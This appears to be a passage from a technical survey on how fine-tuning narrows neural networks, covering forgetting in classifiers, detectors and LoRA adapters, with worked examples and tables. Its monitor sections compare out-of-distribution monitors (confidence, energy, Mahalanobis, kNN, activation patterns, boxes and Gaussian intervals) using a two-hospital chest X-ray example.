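Before retraining, 12 of the 14 networks did worse on the orchard leaves than on public ones, and macro F1 fell by 0.21 on average. The comparison is rough, since the public score covers six classes and the orchard score only four. Averaging their figures for the 14 networks gives the following results on the orchard test images:

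| What they retrained | Mean accuracy | Mean macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | 0.58 |
| Output layers only | 52% | 0.41 |
| Last layers of the network | 79% | 0.67 |
| All layers | 79% | 0.72 |

Retraining all layers gave the best F1 for nine of the fourteen networks, and retraining only the last layers was better for the other five. The best result came from a version of EfficientNet, an image network, whose F1 rose from 0.56 to 0.93 after all its layers were retrained. Another network scored 0.32 after full retraining, compared with 0.62 after retraining only its last layers.

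For ten of the 14 networks, training only the output layers gave a lower F1 than no retraining. This training left the features unchanged, so the original output weights worked better with those features than the retrained ones did. Retraining may have produced worse weights because there were so few images or because of the training settings. Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues take the poor results as confirmation that frozen features are not good enough for the orchard, but the results do not establish how well a carefully trained output layer could do.

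The test set is also very small. The reported accuracies are all multiples of 1/37, so one image changes accuracy by 2.7 points. The orchard collection has only seven leaves with insect damage, so just one or two are available for testing, yet that class determines a quarter of the macro F1. The gain from retraining more than the output layers is large enough to be believable, but the ranking of individual networks is unreliable.

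Cánovas-Rodríguez and colleagues discuss forgetting but give no scores on the public leaves after retraining, so their study measures only the gain. Some forgetting seems likely, because the retraining data included no leaves with mites or bacterial spot, and a network can lower its error on such data by never predicting either condition.

### What narrow retraining costs an object detector

In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured the loss directly in object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in an image and name each one. They retrained detectors that had broad earlier training on collections of 247 images each. Two of these collections have 22 classes. They then returned to COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and looked at 21,861 objects in categories that the detectors had originally learned but that were missing from the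 new label lists.

Their measure, coverage, does not depend on whether the detector names objects correctly. The detector proposes many candidate boxes and selects 300 of them. An object is covered if at least one of those 300 overlaps its true box well enough. Overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The table gives the fall in coverage, in percentage points, after retraining all layers.

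| Detector | New domain | Fall at IoU 0.5 | Fall at IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR | tabletop-22 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| RF-DETR | cardd-22 | 5.9 | 12.0 |
| YOLOX | tabletop-22 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| YOLOX | cardd-22 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | tabletop-22 | 10.0 | 17.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | cardd-22 | 16.4 | 30.1 |
| OWLv2 | tabletop-22 | 20.0 | 52.2 |

After retraining, OWLv2's mean average precision (mAP, the usual detection score) on the new classes rose from 63.8 to 79.8, while its coverage of the old ones at IoU 0.7 fell from 90% to 38%. The new domain's test set contains none of the old objects, so testing on it cannot detect the loss. Bui and colleagues also found two versions of YOLOX that both scored 18.16 mAP on the new domain, though one covered 61% of the old objects and the other 73%.

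Retraining reduced OWLv2's ability to name old objects more than its ability to locate them. OWLv2 can still name old categories after retraining because it takes its labels as text. Its average precision on the old objects fell by 87%, from 55.6 to 7.2, while coverage at IoU 0.5 fell by only about a fifth, from 98% to 78%. The other three detectors had new output layers without the old names, so this comparison covers only one detector and one new domain.

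After retraining, many of the correct boxes that YOLOX seemed to have lost were still among the 8,400 candidates it produces per image. When Bui and colleagues counted all the candidates instead of the top 300, the losses at IoU 0.5 shrank from 10.5 to 0.8 points on one domain and from 17.8 to 2.4 on the other. Retraining had mostly ranked the correct boxes lower. At IoU 0.7, about half of YOLOX's loss remained because the boxes themselves had moved. A fall in accuracy on the original domain therefore does not prove that the network has lost the underlying ability.

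Training fewer layers reduced forgetting in OWLv2. Training just two of its vision layers lowered coverage at IoU 0.7 by about one point, compared with 52 for the whole network. But in three of the seven series of tests, training the whole network was not the most damaging choice. Faster R-CNN lost 37 points on cardd-22 when the experimenters froze its main feature layers and trained the part that proposes boxes, and 30 when they trained everything. They suggest that the box-proposing part distorts more when the features cannot adjust along with it, but they did not test this. The safest number of layers to train depends on the network, and finding it requires measuring accuracy on the old domain as well as the new.

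### Mixing the old weights back in

The standard defences against forgetting either hold the weights near their old values during training or mix old data into the new. Hospital B may not have A's images, and it may already have finished retraining. Bui and colleagues tested a repair that needs no further training and uses only the weights from before and after, $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and $\theta_{\text{new}}$:

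$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{new}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, each weight moves a quarter of the way back to its old value, except output weights whose number changed with the label list, which stay as they are. Moving the weights this far raised coverage of the old objects for each of three detectors on each of two domains, and lowered mAP on the new domain by at most 2.5 points. Larger fractions can lower scores sharply. YOLOX scored 80.0 on tabletop-22 at $\alpha = 0.25$, 66.6 at 0.5 and 24.2 at 0.75.

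The fraction was not specific to one detector. Bui and colleagues chose it using five of the combinations, allowing an average loss of one point on the new domain, and got between 0.25 and 0.27 whichever combination they left out. When they allowed an average loss of five points, the average chosen fraction rose to 0.36, so a team with a different tolerance would need a different fraction.

The mix also includes the stored means and variances of batch normalisation. On YOLOX these accounted for about a third of the recovery on cardd-22 and more than half on tabletop-22. Domain adaptation guides commonly recommend recomputing them on the new domain's images. Doing that instead of mixing them left accuracy on the new domain about the same but lowered coverage at IoU 0.5 by 2.2 and 3.5 points. Recomputing the statistics alone changes the features. Ha and colleagues also install the new domain's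 statistics, but they adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to cancel the effect, so this result does not contradict their method.

### What a LoRA adapter changes

Because a LoRA adapter only adds $BA$ to the frozen weights $W$, mixing the old weights back in takes a very simple form:

$$\alpha W + (1-\alpha)(W + BA) = W + (1-\alpha)\,BA$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the adapter runs at three quarters of its strength, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is off. Bui and colleagues tested networks without adapters, so it is unknown whether $\alpha = 0.25$ would be a good choice here.

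A removable adapter can still do damage while it is on. Its low rank does not limit the size of the change in each direction, so even a small adapter can change many of A's answers. In *LoRA on the Go*, Lee, Das and colleagues (2025) trained separate adapters on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and creative writing (WritingPrompts), then tested each adapter on all three tasks to see what happens when the adapter and the input do not match. The mathematics and medical columns give accuracy in percent, and the writing column gives ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a reference text.

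| Adapter in use | Mathematics test | Medical test | Writing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.8 | 0.5 | 20.1 |
| Mathematics | 14.6 | 0.5 | 20.6 |
| Medical | 2.4 | 63.1 | 20.7 |
| Writing | 1.4 | 0.6 | 22.2 |

The matching adapter performs best on every test. In Lee and colleagues' table, mismatched adapters do worse than the base model in only two of six cases, both in mathematics, and equal or slightly beat it in the other four. The paper nevertheless says that mismatched adapters often fall below the base model.

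The medical test could hardly have shown any harm, because the base model started at 0.5%. Guessing among a handful of options would do far better than that, so the base model was probably failing to answer in the form that the test required, and part of the rise to 63.1% may come from learning that form. The table is good evidence that the right adapter helps and weaker evidence that the wrong one hurts. Even so, using the medical adapter on a medical question instead of either of the others is worth more than 60 points here, which is a strong reason to identify an input's domain before choosing an adapter. (Lee and colleagues choose by how strongly each adapter responds to the input, a method that a later section describes.)

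### Predicting which domains will change

Ideally, a team would know before retraining a model which domains the change will affect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, tried to predict this for language models with a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that re-expresses one layer's activity as a long list of values, nearly all zero. Individual entries often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as a type of mathematical statement.

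Their method rests on the observation that putting worked examples into a model's prompt affects it somewhat like training on them. It has two steps:

- Run the model on the planned training questions, with and without worked examples in the prompt, and note the 100 entries that change most.
- Run it on questions from another domain, with and without worked examples from that domain, and measure how much the same 100 entries change.

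If $h_j$ is the value of entry $j$ and $D$ the set of 100 entries, the score for a domain is the average over its questions of

$$\sum_{j \in D}\left(h_j^{\text{with examples}} - h_j^{\text{without examples}}\right)^2$$

A high score predicts a large change in accuracy on that domain. The first step worked moderately well. In one model, 57 of the 100 entries predicted to change most were among the 100 that changed most in actual training.

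Zhang and colleagues then trained three language models on 817 mathematics problems and tested them on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects. Accuracy fell in nearly every subject. In engineering it fell by 9% to 12% in all three models, while in history it changed by less than 1% in every model. Two of the three models got worse even on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. The correlation between the score and the size of the change was above 0.75 for each model. For one of the models, the correlation was 0.77 after training on programming problems and 0.71 after training on health dialogues.

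These correlations probably overstate how well the method works. For the main test, Zhang and colleagues picked the subjects with the largest and smallest changes, which usually produces a higher correlation than using all the subjects would. The score also predicts only how much accuracy changes, not whether it rises or falls. That mattered little here because accuracy fell almost everywhere, but if some subjects improved and others got worse, a high score could mean either. The method needs questions with worked answers from every domain of interest, and a team that has those could retrain the model and test it, so the score mainly saves a training run.

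The score can help a team decide which old data to include in retraining. Zhang and colleagues added 220 engineering and law questions to the mathematics problems, divided in proportion to the two subjects' scores, and the resulting model performed evenly on both. The method worked much less well with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers instead of from given solutions. The score then correlated only weakly with the change in accuracy, apparently because worked examples in the prompt were a poor guide to which entries would change. The correlation was strong when Zhang and colleagues used the entries that had actually changed, but a team can find those only after training, when it can measure the model's accuracy directly.

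## How does a monitor score which domain an input comes from?

A monitor computes a score for each image and compares it with a threshold. The score can come from the network's output, its internal features, or a second model that predicts the domain. The samples a team has limit which of these it can build. Hospital B has its own X-rays, but it may have none from hospital A, or only an archive that mixes the two hospitals' images without recording where each came from.

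### A worked example with one feature

Suppose one feature, say the graininess of an image, follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a standard deviation of 1 at both hospitals. Its mean is 0 at hospital A, the original domain, and 2 at hospital B, the transferred domain. The log-likelihood ratio is the logarithm of how many times likelier a value $x$ is at B than at A. For these two curves it is

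$$\log\frac{p_B(x)}{p_A(x)} = \frac{x^2}{2} - \frac{(x-2)^2}{2} = 2x - 2$$

No other score separates the two domains better. The ratio is zero at $x = 1$, so if both hospitals send equally many images, the monitor makes the fewest mistakes by labeling an image "transferred" when $x$ is above 1 and "original" when it is below. In a bell curve, 15.9% of values lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, so the monitor mislabels 15.9% of A's images and, by symmetry, 15.9% of B's.

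The AUROC is the probability that a random image from hospital B has a higher value than a random image from hospital A. B's value minus A's has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so this probability is $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$, about 92%, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve below $z$ standard deviations. To accept 95% of B's images, the threshold must be about 0.36. The FPR@95 is the share of A's images above that threshold, about 36%.

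Suppose a knee X-ray has $x = 10$. The ratio is 18, so the image is $e^{18}$ (about 66 million) times more likely at B than at A. But 10 is eight standard deviations from B's mean and ten from A's, so the image fits neither hospital. The ratio only compares the two fits, and it can be extreme even when both are poor. A monitor with three verdicts therefore needs a separate test of fit. For example, it could reject every image more than three standard deviations from both means (below −3 or above 5) and use the ratio only for the rest.

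With samples from A alone, the monitor can estimate A's mean but not the direction in which B lies. Its natural score is therefore the distance from A's mean, $|x|$. This score easily flags the knee X-ray and still separates A from B with an AUROC of 86%.

But lacking B's samples hurts detection more as the number of features grows. If we add 99 independent features that have the same bell curve at both hospitals, they cancel out of the ratio, and its AUROC stays at 92%. The squared distance from A's mean includes all 100 features. It averages 100 on A's images and 104 on B's, with a standard deviation of about 14 for each. Its AUROC is only about 58%, because the shift in one feature is small compared with the ordinary variation of the others combined.

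### Training a domain classifier

Real features do not follow known curves, but a team with samples from both domains can train a classifier to predict the domain. The team runs images from both hospitals through a network, labels each resulting feature vector with its hospital, and trains the classifier on the labeled vectors. This training does not require diagnoses. If the training set is balanced and the classifier's probability $p$ for B is well calibrated, then $\log(p/(1-p))$ estimates the log-likelihood ratio. In the one-feature example, a linear classifier with enough data would learn the score $2x - 2$.

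Like the pneumonia network, a domain classifier must pick one of its known classes, so it assigns the knee X-ray to one of the hospitals. Cheng and colleagues describe an early design by Hendrycks and Gimpel that trains a detector on both familiar and foreign images. The detector takes three inputs: the network's features, its class probabilities, and the error of a second branch that tries to rebuild the image from the features. This error indicates how well an image fits the branch's training data, because a branch trained only on chest X-rays should rebuild a knee X-ray badly. However, the detector still needs foreign images to train on, and future ones may not resemble them.

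The domain classifier's error rate also measures how far apart two domains are. Let $R$ be the set of images that the classifier assigns to B. It is wrong about the share $P_A(R)$ of A's images and the share $1 - P_B(R)$ of B's. With equal numbers of each, its error rate is

$$\varepsilon = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P_A(R) + 1 - P_B(R)\right], \quad\text{so}\quad P_B(R) - P_A(R) = 1 - 2\varepsilon$$

The divergence in the error bound of Ben-David and colleagues was twice the largest gap of this kind. Doubling the gap that the domain classifier finds gives the proxy A-distance (the letter stands for a family of sets, not for hospital A):

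$$\hat{d}_A = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon)$$

It is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 when the classifier makes no mistakes. In the one-feature example, it is 2(1 − 2 × 0.159), or about 1.37. This is only a rough version of the divergence in the bound, which depends on where two classifiers disagree rather than on which images one classifier picks out.

*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for the best possible classifier. Its error is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$, where $TV$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two domains assign to the same set of inputs. A real classifier can only match or exceed that error, so its proxy A-distance tends to understate the true gap. If the team measures the error on the training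 images, the distance tends to overstate the gap instead, because a flexible classifier can memorise those images and reach a distance of 2 even for two identical hospitals. The error rate therefore has to come from images that the classifier has not trained on.

A large proxy A-distance, like a large divergence in the bound, does not imply a large loss of accuracy, because the distance may come from details that the pneumonia network ignores.

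A team sometimes has A's images plus an unsorted archive from both hospitals. Gabetni and colleagues designed a method for this case, called S-PUNA, which works out likely domain labels for the archive:

- Compute how far each archive image lies from its nearest neighbours among A's images, in the feature space of a pretrained network. Label a few of the closest "original" and a few of the farthest "shifted".
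- For each remaining image, compute its mean distance to its nearest neighbours in both groups. Subtract the distance to the original group from the distance to the shifted group. Move the images with the highest values into the original group and those with the lowest into the shifted group.
- Repeat until the spread of the shifted group's features over different directions stops changing, then train an ordinary classifier on the resulting labels.

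Gabetni and colleagues report that this method matches classifiers trained with full domain labels. One weakness is that its first step seeds the new domain with the images farthest from A's, which would probably include any knee X-rays in the archive.

### Reading the network's confidence

The cheapest scores need no stored samples, because they use only the network's raw outputs, called logits. There is one logit $z_i$ per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

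$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest probability is the network's confidence, and a monitor can treat low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar input. But softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image with logits 5 and 1 and an image with logits 10 and 6 both get a confidence of 98%. Energy, another score, also reflects the overall level. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives it as

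$$E = -T\log\sum_i e^{z_i/T}$$

where $T$ is an adjustable temperature. With $T = 1$, the energies of the two images are −5.02 and −10.02, and the lower one counts as more familiar.

Other variants change the softmax probabilities or summarise them differently. Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, is high when probability is spread over many classes. ODIN applies temperature scaling and slightly changes the input to raise confidence, on the theory that this raises it more for familiar inputs. When Cheng and colleagues applied a temperature of 3 to their digit classifier and flagged every input with confidence below 0.6, they caught many of the clothing pictures without worsening results on digits.

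With only two labels, the largest probability and the entropy both depend only on the size of the gap between the two logits. Changing the temperature or replacing confidence with entropy therefore doesn't change the ranking of the images from the two hospitals, so the AUROC stays the same.

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, plotted the softmax outputs of a clothing classifier trained on three classes. The network usually gave one or two of the classes a probability near zero, both for clothing from those three classes and for a fourth kind absent from its training data. They found that confidence thresholds worked poorly when the network was trained on few classes, so thresholds may also work poorly for a network trained on two.

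More recent results are also weak. On an ImageNet benchmark with covariate shift, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 63.4% for the largest softmax probability and 68.4% for energy in detecting images from five foreign collections. Their FPR@95 was 85.4% and 80.3%, respectively. That benchmark tests detection of outside inputs. Separating A's images from B's raises a further problem, because a faint pneumonia in a typical image from B can lower confidence just as an unfamiliar scanner can.

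### Measuring distance in feature space

If hospital A's images occupy one region of feature space, a monitor can measure how far a new image lies from that region. The simplest way is to check each feature separately, but this ignores how features vary together. Suppose two features in A's images each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so when one is high the other almost always is too. For a new image with values (1.5, −1.5), each value is ordinary on its own, but the combination is very unusual.

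The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For a feature vector $f$, a mean $\mu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together, its square is

$$M^2 = (f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

The image at (1.5, −1.5) has $M = 6.7$, while an image at (1.5, 1.5) has $M = 1.5$. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual version, in which each class has its own mean, all classes share one covariance matrix, and the score is the distance to the nearest class mean.

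This works well if the features of each class form a single ellipse-shaped cloud, but they may not. For example, the features of A's pneumonia images might form two separate clouds, one from a portable machine and one from a fixed machine. Their shared mean would lie in the empty space between the clouds, so an image that resembles neither group could get a distance near zero.

The k-nearest-neighbours method (kNN) avoids this problem. It stores the feature vectors of the training images and scores a new image by its distance to the $k$ closest of them. An image between the two clouds has no close neighbours and gets a high score. Yahiaoui and colleagues point out a practical drawback. The monitor has no fixed-size summary, so it has to store and search an index of features that grows with the data.

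A distance method can also produce the two scores needed for three verdicts if it has samples from both hospitals. In the one-feature example, half the difference between the squared distances to A and B equals the log-likelihood ratio, and the smaller distance measures fit. At $x = 10$ the distances are 10 and 8. Even the smaller one is large, so the monitor can reject the image before comparing them.

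### Storing activation patterns

Researchers in formal methods, a field that tries to prove properties of software, developed monitors that record what the network did during training instead of estimating a distribution. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded which neurons were on. Many networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, so each neuron in a ReLU layer is either on (1) or off (0). A layer with five neurons might produce the pattern 10110.

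To build the monitor, the team runs the training images through the network again and stores, for each class, the patterns of the images that the network classified correctly. In use, the network predicts a class, and the monitor compares the new image's pattern with those stored for that class. The number of positions in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance. The monitor raises a warning if this distance is greater than $\gamma$ for every stored pattern. For example, if the only stored pattern is 10110, a new pattern of 10100 is at distance 1, so it would pass with $\gamma = 1$ but not with $\gamma = 0$.

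Changing $\gamma$ affects the monitor a lot. In a layer with 40 neurons, allowing up to two differences makes each stored pattern cover 821 patterns. Cheng and colleagues tested such a layer in a digit classifier that misread 1.19% of its validation images. The last column below is calculated from that error rate and the other two columns.

| Differences allowed ($\gamma$) | Images flagged | Errors among flagged images | Share of all errors flagged |
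|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% |

As $\gamma$ grows, warnings become rarer and more often justified, but the monitor misses more errors. The experiment used only familiar digits, so it measured how well the monitor detects mistakes rather than inputs from another domain.

For the two hospitals, the main limitation of these patterns is that they discard the size of each value. A neuron with a value of 0.1 and one with a value of 10 both count as on. If B's scanner strengthens a feature that is usually on at A, the pattern stays the same. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) proposed using two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals the value falls into.

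Cheng's main aim was to reduce false alarms. While building the monitor, his method computes how far each neuron's value could move if the training input (or an earlier layer's output) changed by a small amount, and stores every pattern within that range. An input that close to a training example can never trigger a warning. On a laboratory race track, this reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of cases, and the monitor still detected situations such as darkness or ice at about the same rate. He called the evaluation preliminary and found that some monitors without any false alarms rarely raised warnings.

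### Drawing boxes around clusters

Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling stored ranges of values instead. For each class, their monitor collects the feature vectors of correctly classified training images, groups them into clusters, and records the lowest and highest value of each feature in each cluster. These limits define a box around the cluster. The monitor accepts a new image if its feature vector lies in any box of the class that the network predicted.

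In a small example, a layer has two neurons, and five training inputs of one class produce the vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box around these vectors runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. A new vector (0.03, 0.35) passes because it falls inside the box, while (0.10, 0.35) fails because its first value is too high.

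The number of clusters matters because one large box can contain a lot of empty space. In the distance example, a single box around the correlated features would be square, and the odd image at (1.5, −1.5) would fall inside one corner. Several small boxes along the diagonal would exclude it. Henzinger and colleagues added clusters until the fit stopped improving by more than a set fraction. They could also enlarge every box by a fixed percentage to reduce false alarms.

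A box monitor, by construction, accepts every image in its own training set. This helps avoid false alarms but makes it harder to tell overlapping domains apart. In the one-feature example, 1,000 images from A would typically produce a box from about −3.2 to 3.2, which would accept 89% of B's images. More images from A would make the box wider.

Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some classes of an image dataset and treated the remaining classes as foreign. Checking 10,000 digit images took about 2 seconds with boxes on four layers and 17 seconds with on-off patterns on one layer. The pattern monitor ran out of memory on a layer with 84 neurons. They also tried tighter shapes than boxes, with limits on pairs of neurons as well as single ones. Boxes on four layers detected more foreign digits with fewer false warnings than the tighter shapes did on one layer, and took 2 seconds instead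 of 121.

The original monitor gives a yes-or-no answer, so it has no AUROC. Yahiaoui and colleagues replaced this answer with a score. For each box of the predicted class, their monitor counts the feature values that fall outside the box's limits, and the lowest count is the image's score. If an image has 40 values outside one box's limits and 3 outside another's, its score is 3. They also extended boxes to convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. For each filter, the monitor records the lowest value, the highest value and the share of positions where the filter is on, so a pattern can move within the image without changing these values. The same kind of box can also enclose values inside LoRA layers, which a later section covers.

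### Gaussian monitors and clustered Gaussian monitors

One unusual training image can stretch a box. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues avoided this by using means and standard deviations instead of extremes. For each class and neuron, their monitor accepts values within two standard deviations of the mean, a range that holds about 95% of a bell curve. In the one-feature example, the range is −2 to 2. The monitor accepts half of B's images, compared with 89% for the box, but rejects about 5% of A's.

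With many neurons, nearly every image has at least one value outside its interval. If 40 neurons were independent, only 13% of familiar images would have all 40 values inside. The monitor therefore counts the neurons whose values are in range and raises a warning if the count is below a threshold.

In Hashemi and colleagues' tests, this simple method usually matched or beat the box monitor, with the clearest advantage on CIFAR-10. Detection also depended on which layer was monitored. On digits, the method detected 44.6% of foreign inputs using the fifth of eight layers and 73.5% using the last. Combining the last four layers raised detection to 80.0%, but it also raised the share of alarms that were false from 6.4% with the last layer to 9.8%.

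The vote treats neurons separately, so it would miss the odd combination at (1.5, −1.5). Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, combined the vote with the box monitor's clustering step. They grouped each class's feature vectors into clusters and calculated separate intervals for each cluster. When the monitor runs, the neurons vote on whether the image fits the closest clusters.

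Each monitor was set to flag 10% of the familiar images that the network classified correctly, then tested on how many of the network's errors it caught. On familiar CIFAR-10 images, the monitor without clusters caught 5.2% of the errors, and the one with three clusters per class caught 21.7%. Flagging 10% of images at random would catch about 10% of the errors, so the first monitor did worse than chance and the second did about twice as well as chance. On German traffic signs, clustering raised the share of errors caught from 21.7% to 49.9%.

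Clustering did not help when the monitor used a full Gaussian distribution, the model behind the Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-10, that monitor caught 24.2% of errors without clusters, 20.1% with two and 16.2% with three. The full Gaussian already includes correlations between neurons, so clustering adds less information. Smaller groups may also make the covariance estimates less reliable, although Hashemi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

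### What each monitor has to store

The table compares the methods for an invented case with 1,024 features, two diagnoses and 50,000 images from one hospital. Every method also needs some samples to choose a threshold.

| Monitor | Samples needed to build it | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability, energy | None | None |
| Mahalanobis distance | One domain, with diagnoses | About 527,000 |
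| k nearest neighbours | One domain | 51.2 million |
| Activation patterns | One domain, with diagnoses | Up to 51.2 million on-off values |
| Boxes, three per diagnosis | One domain, with diagnoses | 12,288 |
| Gaussian intervals, no clusters | One domain, with diagnoses | 4,096 |
| Linear domain classifier | Both domains, with each image's source | 1,025 |
| S-PUNA | Original domain, plus an unsorted mixture | Depends on the final classifier |

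The linear domain classifier is the smallest method in the table after the confidence scores, and the only one that learns directly from labelled examples of both domains. But it doesn't test whether an input fits either domain, so a complete monitor would pair it with one of the methods that model a single domain.

### How the methods compare in a recent test

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compares several of these scores on street scenes. The familiar images came from Cityscapes, a collection of city street photographs. The foreign images showed either unexpected objects or different weather. The weather tests are closer to the example of the two hospitals, because the subject stays the same while the look of the images changes.

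The first four scores in the table come from a network that assigns a class to every pixel and was trained on Cityscapes. GradNorm measures how much the output layer's weights would change if training treated every class as equally correct. The methods in the last two rows model the distribution of features from other networks. A Gaussian mixture describes it as a combination of several bell-shaped distributions, and a normalising flow learns a reversible transformation that turns it into a single standard bell-shaped distribution. All figures are AUROC in percent.

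| Score | Real obstacles | Inserted objects | Artificial fog | Artificial rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 50 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Entropy | 60 | 61 | 64 | 70 |
| k nearest neighbours | 68 | 49 | 57 | 42 |
| GradNorm | 80 | 45 | 98 | 99 |
| Gaussian mixture, network trained on ImageNet | 76 | 84 | 92 | 94 |
| Normalising flow, Grounding DINO | 95 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

Energy was no better than guessing, and kNN was worse on rain, so the rainy images were usually closer to the training images than the clear test images were. GradNorm was excellent on weather but failed on inserted objects. Grounding DINO, a foundation model (a large network with broad earlier training), gave the best results.

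However, the methods in the lower rows use different features as well as different scores, so the table cannot show that a Gaussian mixture is better than kNN. Keser and colleagues also compared scores on the same features, and the benefit of a more elaborate score depended on the network. With Grounding DINO and inserted objects, similarity to the mean feature vector had an AUROC of 61%, a Gaussian mixture 76% and a normalising flow 99%. With CLIP, a foundation model trained on pairs of images and texts, the same three scores had AUROCs of 93%, 94% and 94%.

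Even the best method made more errors when the change was slight. The normalising flow on Grounding DINO's features had an FPR@95 of 0% in heavy artificial fog and 36% in light fog.

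## Does fine-tuning remove the information that the monitor needs?

On the street scenes, the best scores came from the features of a separate foundation model rather than those of the network trained for the task. This may be because training for a narrow task removes information about the domain from a network's features. A monitor that uses those features would then have little information for telling the domains apart, whichever score it computes.

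In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue that when all the training data come from one domain, training must remove the information that identifies that domain. They call this loss domain feature collapse. Hospital B, for example, retrains the network only on its own chest X-rays. Recognising that an image is a chest X-ray from B does not help the network detect pneumonia, so a network that keeps only what helps with the diagnosis will drop that information.

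### The proof and its assumptions

The proof measures information in bits. The entropy $H(u)$ is the uncertainty about $u$. For example, a diagnosis that is positive half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information $I(u;v) = H(u) - H(u|v)$ is how much knowing $v$ reduces that uncertainty. It is zero if $v$ does not help to predict $u$.

A network turns an image $x$ into features $z$, from which it predicts the label $y$. Yang and colleagues assume that training minimises

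$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\, I(z;y)$$

The first term penalises everything that the features retain about the image. The second rewards what they reveal about the label, and $\beta$ sets the balance. The image consists of class features $x_y$, which determine the label, and domain features $x_d$, which are statistically independent of $x_y$. The proof considers only features $z$ that predict the label as well as the whole image does:

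- All such $z$ have the same $I(z;y)$, so only the first term can differ between them. Because the image fully determines $z$, that term equals $H(z)$.
- $H(z)$ is smallest when $z$ records the label and nothing else.
- Anything that $z$ records about $x_d$ is independent of the label, so it raises $H(z)$ without improving the prediction. The best $z$ therefore has $I(x_d;z) = 0$.

Suppose half of B's images show pneumonia and, independently of the diagnosis, half have fine grain and half have medium grain. Features that record only the diagnosis carry 1 bit, and features that also record the grain carry 2. Both predict the diagnosis perfectly, so their losses are $1-\beta$ and $2-\beta$, and minimizing the loss favors the features that omit the grain.

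The assumptions are strong. Ordinary training minimises prediction errors and has no explicit term for compression. Yang and colleagues accept that full compression may not occur in practice. Independence is doubtful too, because a filter in a real network that outlines a faint shadow may also respond to grain.

The theorem rules out a record of the variation within hospital B's data, but a monitor needs to detect differences between B's images and hospital A's. Suppose A's images have coarse grain, which never occurs at B. The loss depends only on B's images, so how the network handles coarse grain doesn't affect it. A network could ignore the difference between fine and medium grain and still produce very unusual features for a coarse image. Whether it also ignores differences absent from B's data depends on how it extrapolates, which only an experiment can settle.

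### What happened on eleven single-domain collections

Yang and colleagues tested their argument on 11 image collections, each from one domain, such as colon tissue, satellite images or playing cards. They withheld a third of the classes in each collection and trained networks on the rest. They then measured how often monitors accepted images of the withheld classes and, separately, images from eight foreign collections, including handwritten digits, street numbers and chest X-rays. They repeated this with five random choices of classes.

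The networks included a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and DINOv2, a foundation model trained on a large image collection without labels. The table gives FPR@95 in percent, averaged over ten of the collections. Yang and colleagues excluded the rock photographs as an outlier.

| Features | Score | New classes, same domain | Foreign domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Softmax confidence | 61.8 | 38.9 |
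| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Energy | 65.3 | 41.4 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | k nearest neighbours | 64.4 | 25.8 |
| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 | Mahalanobis distance | 59.9 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned DINOv2 | k nearest neighbours | 61.9 | 25.4 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | k nearest neighbours | 79.7 | 0.9 |

The two DINOv2 rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same network and score. After fine-tuning, the monitor accepted 25.4% of foreign images, up from 0.9%. It accepted 61.9% of new-class images, down from 79.7%, though both new-class figures are poor.

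The ResNet-50 rows are harder to reconcile with a full collapse. A monitor using softmax confidence accepts 38.9% of foreign images, while one using the Mahalanobis distance accepts 16.2% on the same trained network. Much of the failure with softmax confidence must therefore come from the score itself.

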